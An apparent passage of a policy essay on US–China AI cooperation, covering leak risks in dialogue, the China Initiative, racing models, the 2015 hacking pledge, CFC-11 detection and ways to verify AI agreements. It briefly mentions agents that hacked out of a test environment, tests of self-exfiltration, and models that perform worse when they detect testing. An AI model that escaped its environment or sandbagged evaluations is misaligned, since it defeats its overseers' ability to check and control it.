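Participants can disclose sensitive information without mentioning a secret. Suppose an engineer says that her company has started testing whether its models can help with cyberattacks. Her counterparts may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the company has a model capable enough to need the test. Some participants may also reveal capabilities on purpose because they think it will build trust.

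It is less clear how much harm disclosure does. A rival could use the information to find a weak point, or act more boldly once it knows what it faces. But governments sometimes reveal their strength deliberately to prevent miscalculation, and security officials who lack information often assume the worst. Guest and Williams cite two mathematical models of technology races with different results. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more information about rivals makes a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that it does so only when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

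Guest and Williams judge most subjects by whether people can discuss them without using private information about AI systems. Participants can fairly safely compare how their countries regulate AI, work out what a red line should forbid, or go through published research on models that deceive their developers. They need more care when discussing which dangers regulators should tackle first, since an answer may hint at what an unreleased model has done. They should not explain in detail how a company protects its model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned.

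Some technical work is also suitable for cooperation. Anomaly detection flags unusual behaviour or input in an AI system but does little to make the system better at its job. Guest and Williams also favour research on how AI systems interact, because one country may be unable to fix failures involving systems with many different owners.

It is harder to decide which tests of dangerous abilities to share. Guest and Williams would share details of tests for "evasive" abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself to a server its developer does not control. Like Knight and Singer, they would hold back methods for drawing out offensive abilities, such as knowledge of how to build a biological weapon. A rival could use offensive abilities, but it is less clear what it would gain from an AI system that its own people cannot control.

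This distinction was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 left their test environment by hacking, so a good test of whether an agent can escape now partly tests whether it can attack a network. Guest and Williams themselves warned that tests of a model's independence could help people build better agents.

### A safer subject and a riskier one

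*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to joint research. American and Chinese researchers already collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for Americans since 2017, when it overtook Britain, although a large majority of American papers have no foreign author. These counts show that a great deal of knowledge already moves between the two countries, but they don't measure how much of it was sensitive.

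Bucknall and colleagues name four risks. Joint work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help one rival catch up with the other, reveal other sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They do not score the two subjects below, but their reasoning gives roughly this result:

| Risk | A shared standard for reporting AI incidents | Joint tests of a model's cyberattack skills |
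|---|---|---|
| Advancing dangerous capabilities everywhere | Very low, because the standard mostly writes down what both sides know | Fairly low, though developers may start competing for high scores |
| Helping a rival catch up | Very low, for the same reason | High, because testers share ways to get the best performance out of a model |
| Revealing other secrets | Low if the standard covers kinds of incident and not particular systems | High, because realistic tests draw on knowledge of real networks |
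| Giving a partner the chance to do harm | Low, though either side may bend the standard to favour its own companies | High if testers get access to each other's models and equipment |

Testing has helped developers improve their models before. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. The instruction helps testers measure the most a model can do, and developers have since built it into some of their products.

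Bucknall and colleagues think verification research and shared protocols suit rivals better than joint evaluations or shared infrastructure. A method for confirming how much computing power went into training a model checks a claim the developer has already made, without improving the model. Both sides are also more likely to trust a method they helped develop. Because one side could build in a flaw that lets it cheat later, Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders to find such flaws. They favor shared protocols because each side can contribute knowledge the other already has.

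Bessent expected the official dialogue between Washington and Beijing to cover methods for testing models before release, which is one of the harder subjects. Officials could start with the reliability of tests in general, such as how to tell whether the test questions were in a model's training data. That would reveal much less than discussing how to draw out a model's most dangerous skills.

Neither study estimates how much has leaked so far. Both largely leave aside the benefits of cooperation, and Guest and Williams exclude espionage against attendees. Leaks through dialogue are probably small compared with what Chinese companies learn from published research and from copying American models through distillation. The exception would be an engineer with access to an unreleased model who says too much. Organisers can reduce that risk by fixing the agenda in advance and agreeing with her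 employer on what she may discuss.

### What investigations did to scientists in America

In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. The same year, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began asking universities about scientists who had not disclosed foreign support. Both had legitimate reasons, since China had spied on American weapons laboratories and a funder needs to know who else is paying a scientist.

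The China Initiative produced poor results. It brought charges against about two dozen academic scientists, most of them of Chinese origin, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. Thorp (2022) wrote in *The China Initiative must end* that there was very little evidence, if any, that trade secrets had reached China. The Justice Department announced the programme's end in February 2022.

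For *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent about their experience of this period. The respondents were tenured and tenure-track staff at American universities, surveyed between December 2021 and March 2022 (Xinhua, 2023). Over a third felt unwelcome in the United States, 72% felt unsafe, and 86% found it harder to recruit top international students than five years earlier (*In the aftermath of 'The China Initiative'*, 2023). A brief from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on China's economy, adds that 61% had considered leaving the country and 45% avoided applying for federal grants.

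Some of this fear may have come from the hostility many Asian Americans faced during the pandemic, when the survey took place. People with bad experiences may also have been more likely to reply. Two of the five researchers chair a committee at the Asian American Scholar Forum, which campaigns on the issue. But Xie and colleagues also traced scientists' movements through the institutions listed on their papers and found that departures from the United States rose by 75% after 2018. Two-thirds of those who left went to China, which was a bad result if the purpose was to keep knowledge from reaching China.

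In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) measured how those tensions affected research output by comparing two groups of life scientists in the United States. The first group, of 35,140, had written at least one paper with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014. The second, of 78,086, had worked with foreigners in other countries but not in China. The first group was more productive to begin with, so Jia and colleagues compared how each group's output changed between 2015–18 and 2019–21.

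The scientists with Chinese partners published 2.1% fewer papers in the main medical database than they would have by following the other group's trend. Citations of their papers fell by 10.1%. Jia and colleagues cannot tell whether the papers got worse or other scientists became less willing to cite them. The scientists also did not make up for the lost Chinese collaborations by working more with other countries.

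The decline began in 2019, and leaving out papers about Covid-19 did not change the result. Both findings count against the main alternative explanation, which is that the pandemic caused the decline because China closed its borders for longer than most countries. The decline also appeared at most universities and was no worse at those with publicly known investigations. This is consistent with scientists fearing that they would be investigated next, but also with any other strain on work with China after 2018.

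Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists, and most were reluctant to start or continue projects in China. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years, and one of their laboratories had nearly closed. Others had depended on equipment in China or recruited their best students there. In a separate study, described in *Study Finds Racial Profiling of Scientists of Chinese Descent* (Diverse: Issues In Higher Education), most of the people considering leaving were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers on temporary visas.

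These harms come from how the American government responded to contact, so the government can reduce them. *Pandora's Box* reports that Monica Bertagnolli, the NIH's director at the time, acknowledged that "certain government actions" had created a "difficult climate" for Asian American researchers, and said the NIH was working with universities on guidelines. Clear written rules on what to disclose would help most, especially if a scientist who followed them could count on keeping her grant. This matters particularly for biosecurity, because the people who would work with China on disease surveillance or DNA screening come from the fields that Jia and colleagues studied.

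### Legal risks in China

Chinese participants may have more to lose. They face professional risk if they depart from the Party's line, and since July 2023 a revised counter-espionage law has covered documents and data "related to national security and interests". That wording is broad enough to leave an engineer unsure whether she may describe a dangerous test result to foreigners. The size of this danger is uncertain because a survey like Xie's would be hard to carry out in China.

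A law that took effect in January 2017 governs overseas non-governmental organisations (NGOs) working in China. A foreign foundation or think tank that wants an office on the mainland must find an approved Chinese body to sponsor it and register with the police. For a single project, it can instead work through a Chinese partner, which files the paperwork. The law bans political activity, and 80,000 Hours notes that China's rules also ban fundraising in the country.

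The law also forbids Chinese people and institutions from accepting a foreign NGO's money for activities if the NGO has neither registered nor filed. An American donor who pays a Beijing researcher to write about AI risk without doing either could therefore get the researcher into trouble while remaining safe in the US. Exchanges between universities largely fall under other rules, which is one reason to run joint work through universities.

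To protect Chinese participants, organisers can keep to public information, ask a Chinese institution to host, and let the participants decide what to publish and whether to be named. Each of these measures involves the Chinese government more closely in the meeting. A host has to satisfy the authorities, and a scientist who asks her employer for permission will probably be more careful about what she says. As meetings become safer for the Chinese participants, foreigners may therefore learn less from them.

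### The danger of a bad introduction

In the 2018 career review from 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd and Brian Tse argued against promoting effective altruism to a mass audience in China. Their main reason was that a bad first impression is hard to undo, because articles and websites stay online and people remember the first version they heard. 80,000 Hours had learned this in Britain and the United States, where many people still thought it mainly advised them to earn a lot and give the money away, years after it had begun saying otherwise.

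Translation makes the problem worse. The first Chinese name for effective altruism suggested great self-sacrifice, sounded foreign and resembled a political ideology, which could have alarmed officials. One possible term for "existential risk" was nearly the same as the title of a computer game. The Chinese government is also wary of outside groups that encourage grassroots change, and 80,000 Hours thought that being blacklisted would be nearly irreversible. Todd and Tse thought that if a movement ever grew in China, people who knew the country well would have to write its materials from scratch.

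People who want translations reply that if they stay silent, others will introduce the subject and define it, perhaps with hostility or from outdated sources. A small group of interested readers also needs something to read in its own language. Both sides could accept a translation that Chinese speakers test on a few readers before anyone publicises it.

The argument for waiting is still strong for effective altruism as a movement, because an organisation can publish next year what it holds back today but cannot easily recover from a ban. The argument is weaker for AI risk, which Chinese officials and state media now discuss in their own terms. Some of that coverage presents American calls for caution as an attempt to hold China back, and many readers may first encounter the subject this way. Foreigners who stay quiet leave that account unanswered, though a Chinese scientist could usually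 answer it more persuasively.

### Meddling abroad, serving Beijing at home

The charge of meddling is partly fair even when the foreigner means well. Many Americans would object if a Chinese foundation paid Washington think tanks to change American AI policy, and American law may require people who do political work for foreign principals to register. Chinese officials can reasonably apply the same standard to American foundations. Schneider's proposal that donors pay for China analysts in their own countries avoids most of this problem. So does open scientific work in which Chinese institutions help choose the subject, as they did with the Tianjin biosecurity guidelines.

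Advocates of engagement also face criticism at home. Guest and Williams note that American policymakers sometimes complain that Washington has to make concessions just to get a dialogue. Critics can also argue that Chinese participants may be repeating an official position. Yaqi Li's essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026) supports cooperation but concedes this point. CnAISDA includes bodies with direct government ties, so Western researchers have to ask whether a Chinese co-author's view is her own.

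Li argues that Washington should treat unofficial talks as "intelligence, not concession", because they show Americans how Chinese thinking is changing. He also wants Congress not to make research funding depend on avoiding Chinese partners. The first argument may work in Washington, but it will confirm the suspicions of a Chinese security official who reads it. Advocates would do better with a defence they could repeat in both capitals, such as that each government needs to know how the other tests dangerous systems.

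Accusations of serving Beijing can also damage a person's other work. An American who campaigns for stricter AI rules may lose influence with Congress if opponents call her a friend of China, even if her meetings in Beijing had nothing to do with those rules. Organisations that both engage with China and campaign at home could publish their funding and the subjects of their meetings, which would at least make false accusations easier to rebut.

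### Which channels bear which costs

Every channel, including official talks, attracts some suspicion at home. The risk of leaks depends more on the subject than on the channel, but joint research creates the most opportunities for them because partners may share code and data for months. Safety pledges and technical standards reveal little. Their main risk is that one side may shape the rules to suit its own companies.

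The legal dangers vary more from group to group. American investigations fell mainly on researchers with federal grants and Chinese partners. China's NGO law affects foundations and think tanks more than diplomats or companies. Organisers can avoid much of the law's burden by meeting in Singapore, although the Chinese participants are still subject to Chinese law when they return home.

A narrow agenda protects against leaks much better than it protects participants from investigation. The NIH asked whether scientists had disclosed their foreign ties, and Jia and colleagues found harm well outside the fields related to national security. An American who discusses only published research with Chinese colleagues can still lose a grant if she fails to report funding from China.

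## Whether agreements with China can be checked and kept

The costs of contact are easier to justify if it leads to agreements that both governments keep. Whether a government keeps one depends on what it could gain by cheating and on what it expects the other side to do. Suppose the United States and China each have to choose between holding back on a dangerous kind of AI and racing to build it. In this invented example, higher numbers are better:

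| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The US holds back | 4 for each country | 0 for the US, 3 for China |
| The US races | 3 for the US, 0 for China | 2 for each country |

Both countries prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, and for each the worst outcome is holding back alone. Let p be the probability Washington assigns to China holding back. The United States has an expected payoff of 4p if it holds back and 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2 if it races, so holding back is better only when p is above 2/3. Beijing faces the same calculation. If each government gives the other a 50% chance of holding back, both will race, even though both would prefer mutual restraint.

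If the payoff from racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2, which is more than the 4p from holding back at every probability. Washington would do better by racing even if it were certain that China would hold back, because it would get 5 instead of 4.

Talks that build trust can therefore produce restraint when racing alone is worth 3, but not when it is worth 5. In their trust dilemma, Katzke and Futerman assume that governments prefer mutual restraint to winning. President Trump's remarks about winning suggest that he prefers to win, and McGuire thinks Beijing puts catching up first. If both governments have these priorities, better personal relations between negotiators will not be enough to produce restraint.

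A government might still hold back if it feared the technology more. Suppose it thinks racing carries a 40% chance of a disaster worth zero to everyone. Racing alone is then worth 3 on average instead of 5, and mutual racing is worth 1.2 instead of 2. Holding back becomes the better choice if the government thinks the other side is more than about 55% likely to hold back too.

Verification and penalties can have a similar effect. If a government that cheats loses 3 points when caught, and the chance of being caught is 2/3, racing alone again yields 3 points on average. Each government must still think the other is fairly likely to hold back, but this is easier to believe of a rival that expects to be caught if it cheats.

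Verification can help even without a penalty for cheating, because early discovery reduces the harm from wrongly trusting the other side. In the original example, suppose the United States discovers Chinese cheating early enough to restart its own programme and gets a payoff of 1 instead of 0. It then needs to be only 50% confident that China will show restraint, down from 67%.

A reward for compliance could replace the penalty for breaking an agreement. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, the pact needs no court or police force to enforce it. Renting computing power to China in return for safety measures would have a similar structure.

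### When knowing more makes a race worse

Inspections also let each side see how far the other has got, which can be dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn skill level and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Each team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster for everyone.

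Their formulas give the risk of disaster when two teams each regard the other's victory as no better than a disaster. Suppose differences in skill can matter up to twice as much as dropping all precautions. If neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, both choose complete safety and the risk is zero. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own skill, and 42% if each also knows the other's.

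The risk rises because two teams that discover they are close can each hope to win by cutting a few precautions. A team that knows only its own skill takes large risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when teams are less hostile and skill matters less. With enmity at half its maximum and the range of skill at a quarter of its earlier size, the formulas give a 78% risk when each team knows only its own skill and 67% when each also knows its rival's.

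In this model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck, so a country slightly behind can still win. They found that openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy unless a small lead makes victory much more likely. Countries compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability. Those that learn they are close gain little from neglecting safety when luck matters a lot.

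Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the danger of secrecy, but most of the American build-up came after Washington knew it was ahead. Nikita Khrushchev had boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when Washington learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. Sputnik is a better example of the danger of openness. After the Soviet launch showed Washington how close the race was, President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme a higher priority.

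Neither model includes a treaty, so they can't show how information would affect two countries that have already accepted a limit. They do give negotiators a reason to prefer narrow checks. An inspector could confirm that a training run stayed below an agreed size without reporting how good the resulting AI system was. Because Chinese AI models are close behind American ones, telling each side exactly how close could make both more reckless if they believe a small lead will decide the race.

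### The pledge against commercial hacking

In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. The promise did not cover spying for national security. *A New Old Threat*, a Council on Foreign Relations brief by Segal and Laskai, describes how the promise came about. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with stealing trade secrets in May 2014. In the summer of 2015, news reports suggested that the United States was ready to sanction Chinese state-owned companies and senior officials. Xi was about to make his first state visit to Washington, and Beijing sent a high-ranking Party official, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate.

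The number of detected break-ins fell sharply. The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Its *Redline Drawn* (2016) counted 262 successful break-ins over nearly three and a half years, 182 of them in the United States. Segal and Laskai read the data as showing that the groups were active in 60 networks in February 2013 and in fewer than ten in May 2016. American security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China appeared to be keeping its promise, according to Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

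But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge can't have started it. The timing better fits the criminal charges of May 2014. It also fits Xi's campaign against officers who used state resources for their own ends, and his effort to bring military hacking under central control. FireEye thinks all of these contributed, along with public exposure of Chinese operations. The pledge may have helped keep the numbers low after September 2015.

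The data also don't measure exactly what the two presidents prohibited. FireEye counted break-ins of every kind, including attacks on governments. Lawfare, a legal and security site, pointed out that companies were still among the victims after the pledge. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. One group collected files on navigation software, which could help an army or a commercial competitor. FireEye could not tell which of them benefited without knowing who used the data.

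Even finding out who was responsible for a hack takes a lot of inference. FireEye's analysts compare the tools hackers use, the hours they work, the language settings in their software and the servers they attack from, and write that they never get a "smoking gun". They see mostly their own customers' networks, and a group that has learned to hide looks the same in the data as one that has stopped. A link to China doesn't prove that the government broke its promise, because some of the groups may have been contractors, criminals or patriotic volunteers whom it did not direct.

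By 2018 several security companies were reporting new Chinese attacks on American businesses. In November 2017 the Justice Department had charged three employees of a Chinese security company, Boyusec, with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the navigation company Trimble. A year later Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency was asked whether China was violating the agreement. "We think they are," he answered, though he added that the number of attacks had dropped dramatically, according to South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*

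Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for why the attacks resumed. Beijing may never have meant to stop, and may have used the pledge to win diplomatic credit while it moved the work from easily detected military units to more skilled hackers in the Ministry of State Security. Or Beijing may have kept its promise until the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese technology companies, and then decided it had little left to gain. They note that Chinese attacks increased in Southeast Asia even as they fell in the United States, which suggests the restraint depended on relations with Washington.

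If the second explanation is right, the penalty stopped working because China already faced much of it for other reasons. A threat of sanctions deters cheating only if the country can avoid them by keeping the agreement. An AI agreement would have the same problem if Washington planned to tighten chip controls whether or not Beijing complied.

### How scientists caught a banned gas

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, is a more encouraging example. It banned all production of CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, from 2010. Governments report their own production to the treaty's secretariat, and they reported that it had ended. Old foam and cooling equipment still leaked the gas, but the leaks should have shrunk as the stock ran down.

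In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere, announced that CFC-11 emissions had risen instead. Emissions in 2014–16 were more than 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, above the 2002–12 average, according to NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*. The team used stations far from any factory, which measure how much of the gas is in the air worldwide. Because scientists know roughly how fast CFC-11 breaks down, they can calculate from these measurements how much new gas has entered the air.

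Scientists can't tell much from remote stations about which country is responsible, so they used two stations in eastern Asia, outside China, that pick up plumes of polluted air. When a plume contained extra CFC-11, they used wind records to trace where the air had been. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues reported that at least 40% to 60% of the global increase came from eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

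China's environment ministry disputed the findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties for illegal producers, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* It had begun inspecting factories in late 2018, before the 2019 paper identified eastern China as a source.

*A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) found that world CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, give or take 6,000, to about 52,000 tonnes. Sunyoung Park and colleagues (2021) found that emissions from eastern China rose from about 7,000 tonnes a year in 2008–12 to 15,000 in 2014–17, then fell to 5,000 in 2019. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) attributes about 60% of the world decline to eastern China, plus or minus 30 percentage points.

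Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride and usually produce another banned gas, CFC-12, alongside it. Park and colleagues also found that emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 from eastern China rose and fell in a similar pattern to those of CFC-11. This makes it more likely that factories had been producing new CFC-11, not just releasing old stock.

Montzka and colleagues think stricter enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused the fall in emissions, and it is hard to think of a better explanation. The timing fits, and Chinese regulators had a way to act on the information. The pandemic can't have caused the fall, because emissions were back to their old level before the end of 2019. But Chinese inspectors found much less illegal production than the air measurements implied, perhaps because some producers stopped before an inspector arrived. Without the foreign stations,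 the inspection results would have made the problem look much smaller than it was.

Scientists have not found where the rest of the extra emissions came from, because no station covers some parts of the world well. Global emissions in 2019 may still have been 2,000 to 24,000 tonnes higher than they would have been without illegal production. Foam made with the newly produced gas will leak for years. By 2021 and 2022, though, researchers were also measuring carbon tetrachloride at two sites inside eastern China (*CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022*).

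CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado, calls this the first known substantive violation of the treaty. China probably corrected it because the offenders seem to have been factories breaking Chinese law, and Beijing had little reason to protect them. In the hacking case, the state itself was a suspect. The evidence of the treaty violation was also much better than the evidence of hacking. The gas drifted across the border to stations that could measure it without Beijing's permission, and because the treaty banned all new production, nobody had to work out the producer's motive.

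### Checking AI chips and data centres

AI training needs large numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, though it gives off nothing as distinctive as CFC-11. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that governments could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even if they needed to do so very soon. But verification would take substantial political will and some participation from the monitored countries. Beijing could keep foreign inspectors out of a data centre, though it could not stop foreigners from measuring CFC-11 in the air.

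Inspectors could start by counting chips. Few companies can make the most advanced ones, so an inspector could record each chip at the factory, follow it to a data centre and return from time to time to confirm it was still there. This is ordinary inspection work, much like accounting for nuclear material. Chips that companies have already sold are harder to count. Epoch AI's highest estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China is more than five times its lowest, so an inspector who began today would not know how many to look for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists tracking existing chips and the supply chain among the tasks that governments have to begin early.

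A full list of chips would reveal each country's total computing power. A rival could also use it to choose which buildings to attack if the agreement collapsed, and China might have to explain how it got some of its hardware.

An inspector who finds a data centre still has to work out what it is being used for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would allow existing AI services to continue but prohibit large-scale training. It suggests monitoring a building's power use, heat and network traffic from outside for "some clues". A large site that draws steady power but exchanges little data with customers might be training a model, or it might be doing scientific calculations. Satellites can already detect much of this, so outside monitoring would reveal few of the owner's secrets.

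The draft would also let inspectors limit how fast chips can exchange data with each other. When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly share corrections to it. Chips that only answer customers' questions exchange less data, so a limit could make large-scale training very slow but leave a chatbot usable. The draft also proposes limits on the speed of calculation and memory for the same reason.

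The distinction is less clear for reinforcement learning. A model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well, so much of the work looks like serving customers. Developers would also have a reason to invent training methods that need less communication, and inspectors would have to adjust the limits as such methods appeared. According to the draft, governments already monitor many private facilities continuously. But an owner who accepts inspectors from his own government may object strongly to inspectors from a rival.

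### Checking training runs and finished models

A developer could prove what it had trained by saving a copy of the model at regular intervals and recording which data it used next. An inspector would later pick some intervals at random, rerun the calculations and check whether they led to the next saved copy. If the records for 2% of the intervals were false and a rerun always exposed a false one, checking 100 intervals would give about an 87% chance of catching the developer.

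This method catches false records, but it can't reveal a second training run on chips that the developer never declared. It therefore depends on an accurate chip count. Chips also don't always produce exactly the same result twice, so inspectors would have to tolerate small differences, and a developer might learn to hide cheating within them.

A rerun needs the model's weights, its code and some of its training data, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. To protect them, the inspector could do the rerun in a data centre that both countries trust and leave with only a yes-or-no answer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists such centres among the tools that need early work, along with FlexHEGs (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), which are secure devices for AI chips that could confirm that a chip had followed an agreed rule. Each country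 would worry that the other had hidden a flaw in the equipment. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders to attack it. This would help with the software, but both sides would also need to take sample devices apart to check the hardware.

Tests of finished models are the most familiar of these checks, since government institutes and companies in both countries already run them. To check compliance with an agreement, the inspector must also know that the company released the same model she tested. The company could publish a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights. Changing the weights would change the code, but nobody could work out the weights from the code. The inspector could then compare the fingerprint of the model in use with that of the model she tested.

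The fingerprint would not prove that the test was reliable. A model may perform worse when it detects a test, and a skilled user may later draw out an ability that the inspector missed. A test can show that a model is dangerous, but passing it is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

| What inspectors check | How ready the method is | What the country or company has to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Possible now for new chips; poor for those already sold | Total computing power and the sites that hold it |
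| A data centre, from outside | Possible now, but gives only clues | Little beyond what satellites can see |
| Limits on links between chips | A proposal; developers may find ways round it | The layout of the equipment, and access to it |
| Records of a training run | Needs a trusted place to rerun the work | Weights, code and data, at least inside that place |
| Abilities of a finished model | In regular use, but can miss abilities | Access to the model, and perhaps dangerous results |

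Model tests would mostly burden American companies, since many leading Chinese models are already open to download. A chip count might be harder on China because of the smuggled hardware. Negotiators could therefore strike a balanced bargain in which Washington gives more access to models and Beijing gives a fuller account of its chips.

Every verification method has gaps, so inspectors would do better to combine several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification for large-scale AI. A company might fake its training records, but it would find it harder to also hide its chips, explain its electricity use and keep every engineer quiet. Smaller projects would be much easier to hide, so these methods suit an agreement on the largest training runs better than one covering every dangerous use of AI.

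The checks would also have to work quickly. About five years passed between the first unexpected emissions of CFC-11 and the paper that reported them. The ozone layer could recover from that delay, but a country that discovered secret AI training five years late would be too late to respond. When one country is only months behind the other, inspectors would need to find a violation within weeks.

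The United States has also been reluctant to accept inspectors. It turned down inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, and American AI companies would probably fight hard to keep Chinese inspectors away from their models. Without inspections, both governments would have to rely on promises like those AI companies made in Seoul, which several Chinese and Western companies have not kept.

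These methods can't check most of what Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI so far. No power meter can show whether a person controls the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and neither country would let the other examine its command systems. The Lima statement can still hold if each government thinks that handing the decision to a machine would endanger itself, because neither would then gain anything by cheating. The planned incident channel is easier to check, because the victim's own records would show how long the other government took to send a warning.
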